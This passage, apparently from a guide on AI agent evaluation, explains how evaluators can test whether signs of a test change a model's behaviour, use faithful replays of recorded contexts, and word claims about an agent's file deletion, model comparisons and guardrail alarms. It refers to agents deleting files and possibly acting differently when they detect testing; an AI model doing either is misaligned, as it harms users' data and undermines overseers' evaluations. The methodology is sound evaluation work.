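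Evaluators can find out whether signs of a test matter by changing only those signs and comparing the rates, which again requires only chances. They can also start from contexts recorded in real use. If a model receives exactly the text it had before an incident, it computes the same probabilities as before, apart from rounding differences, so the fact that this is a replay can't change its behavior at that point. This protection weakens once the agent acts and someone has to simulate the results, or once the investigator edits the prompt into a text that never occurred in use.

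### What evaluators can write

The wordings below use the agent's figures where they apply. Those in the last column need further evidence or assumptions.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Many fresh runs with and without the line | "The line raises the chance of deletion from 3% to 88% in this situation." | "Without the line, this deletion would not have happened." |
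| The same two rates, with settled outcomes assumed | "The probability that the line was necessary is at least 96.6%." | "The line was necessary." |
| A faithful replay with the original noise but without the line | "With this noise and this software, the agent would have kept the file." | "The agent keeps the file without the line." |
| Resampling from a later branch point | "If someone had removed the line after the agent wrote its plan, the chance of deletion would have been 70%." | "Without the line, the chance would have been 70%." |
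| Average scores with shared noise | "Model A scores two points higher than model B on these tasks." | "Model A is better on the tasks where their answers differed." |
| Pairwise win rates with separate noise | "A fresh answer from model A beats a fresh answer from model B 39% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time." | "Model A gives better answers on average." |
| A guardrail run on recorded transcripts | "The guardrail would have raised an alarm at this step." | "The guardrail would have prevented the incident." |
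| A thousand test runs without a deletion | "In tests like these, the chance of deletion is probably below 0.3%." | "The agent will delete fewer than three files per thousand runs in use." |
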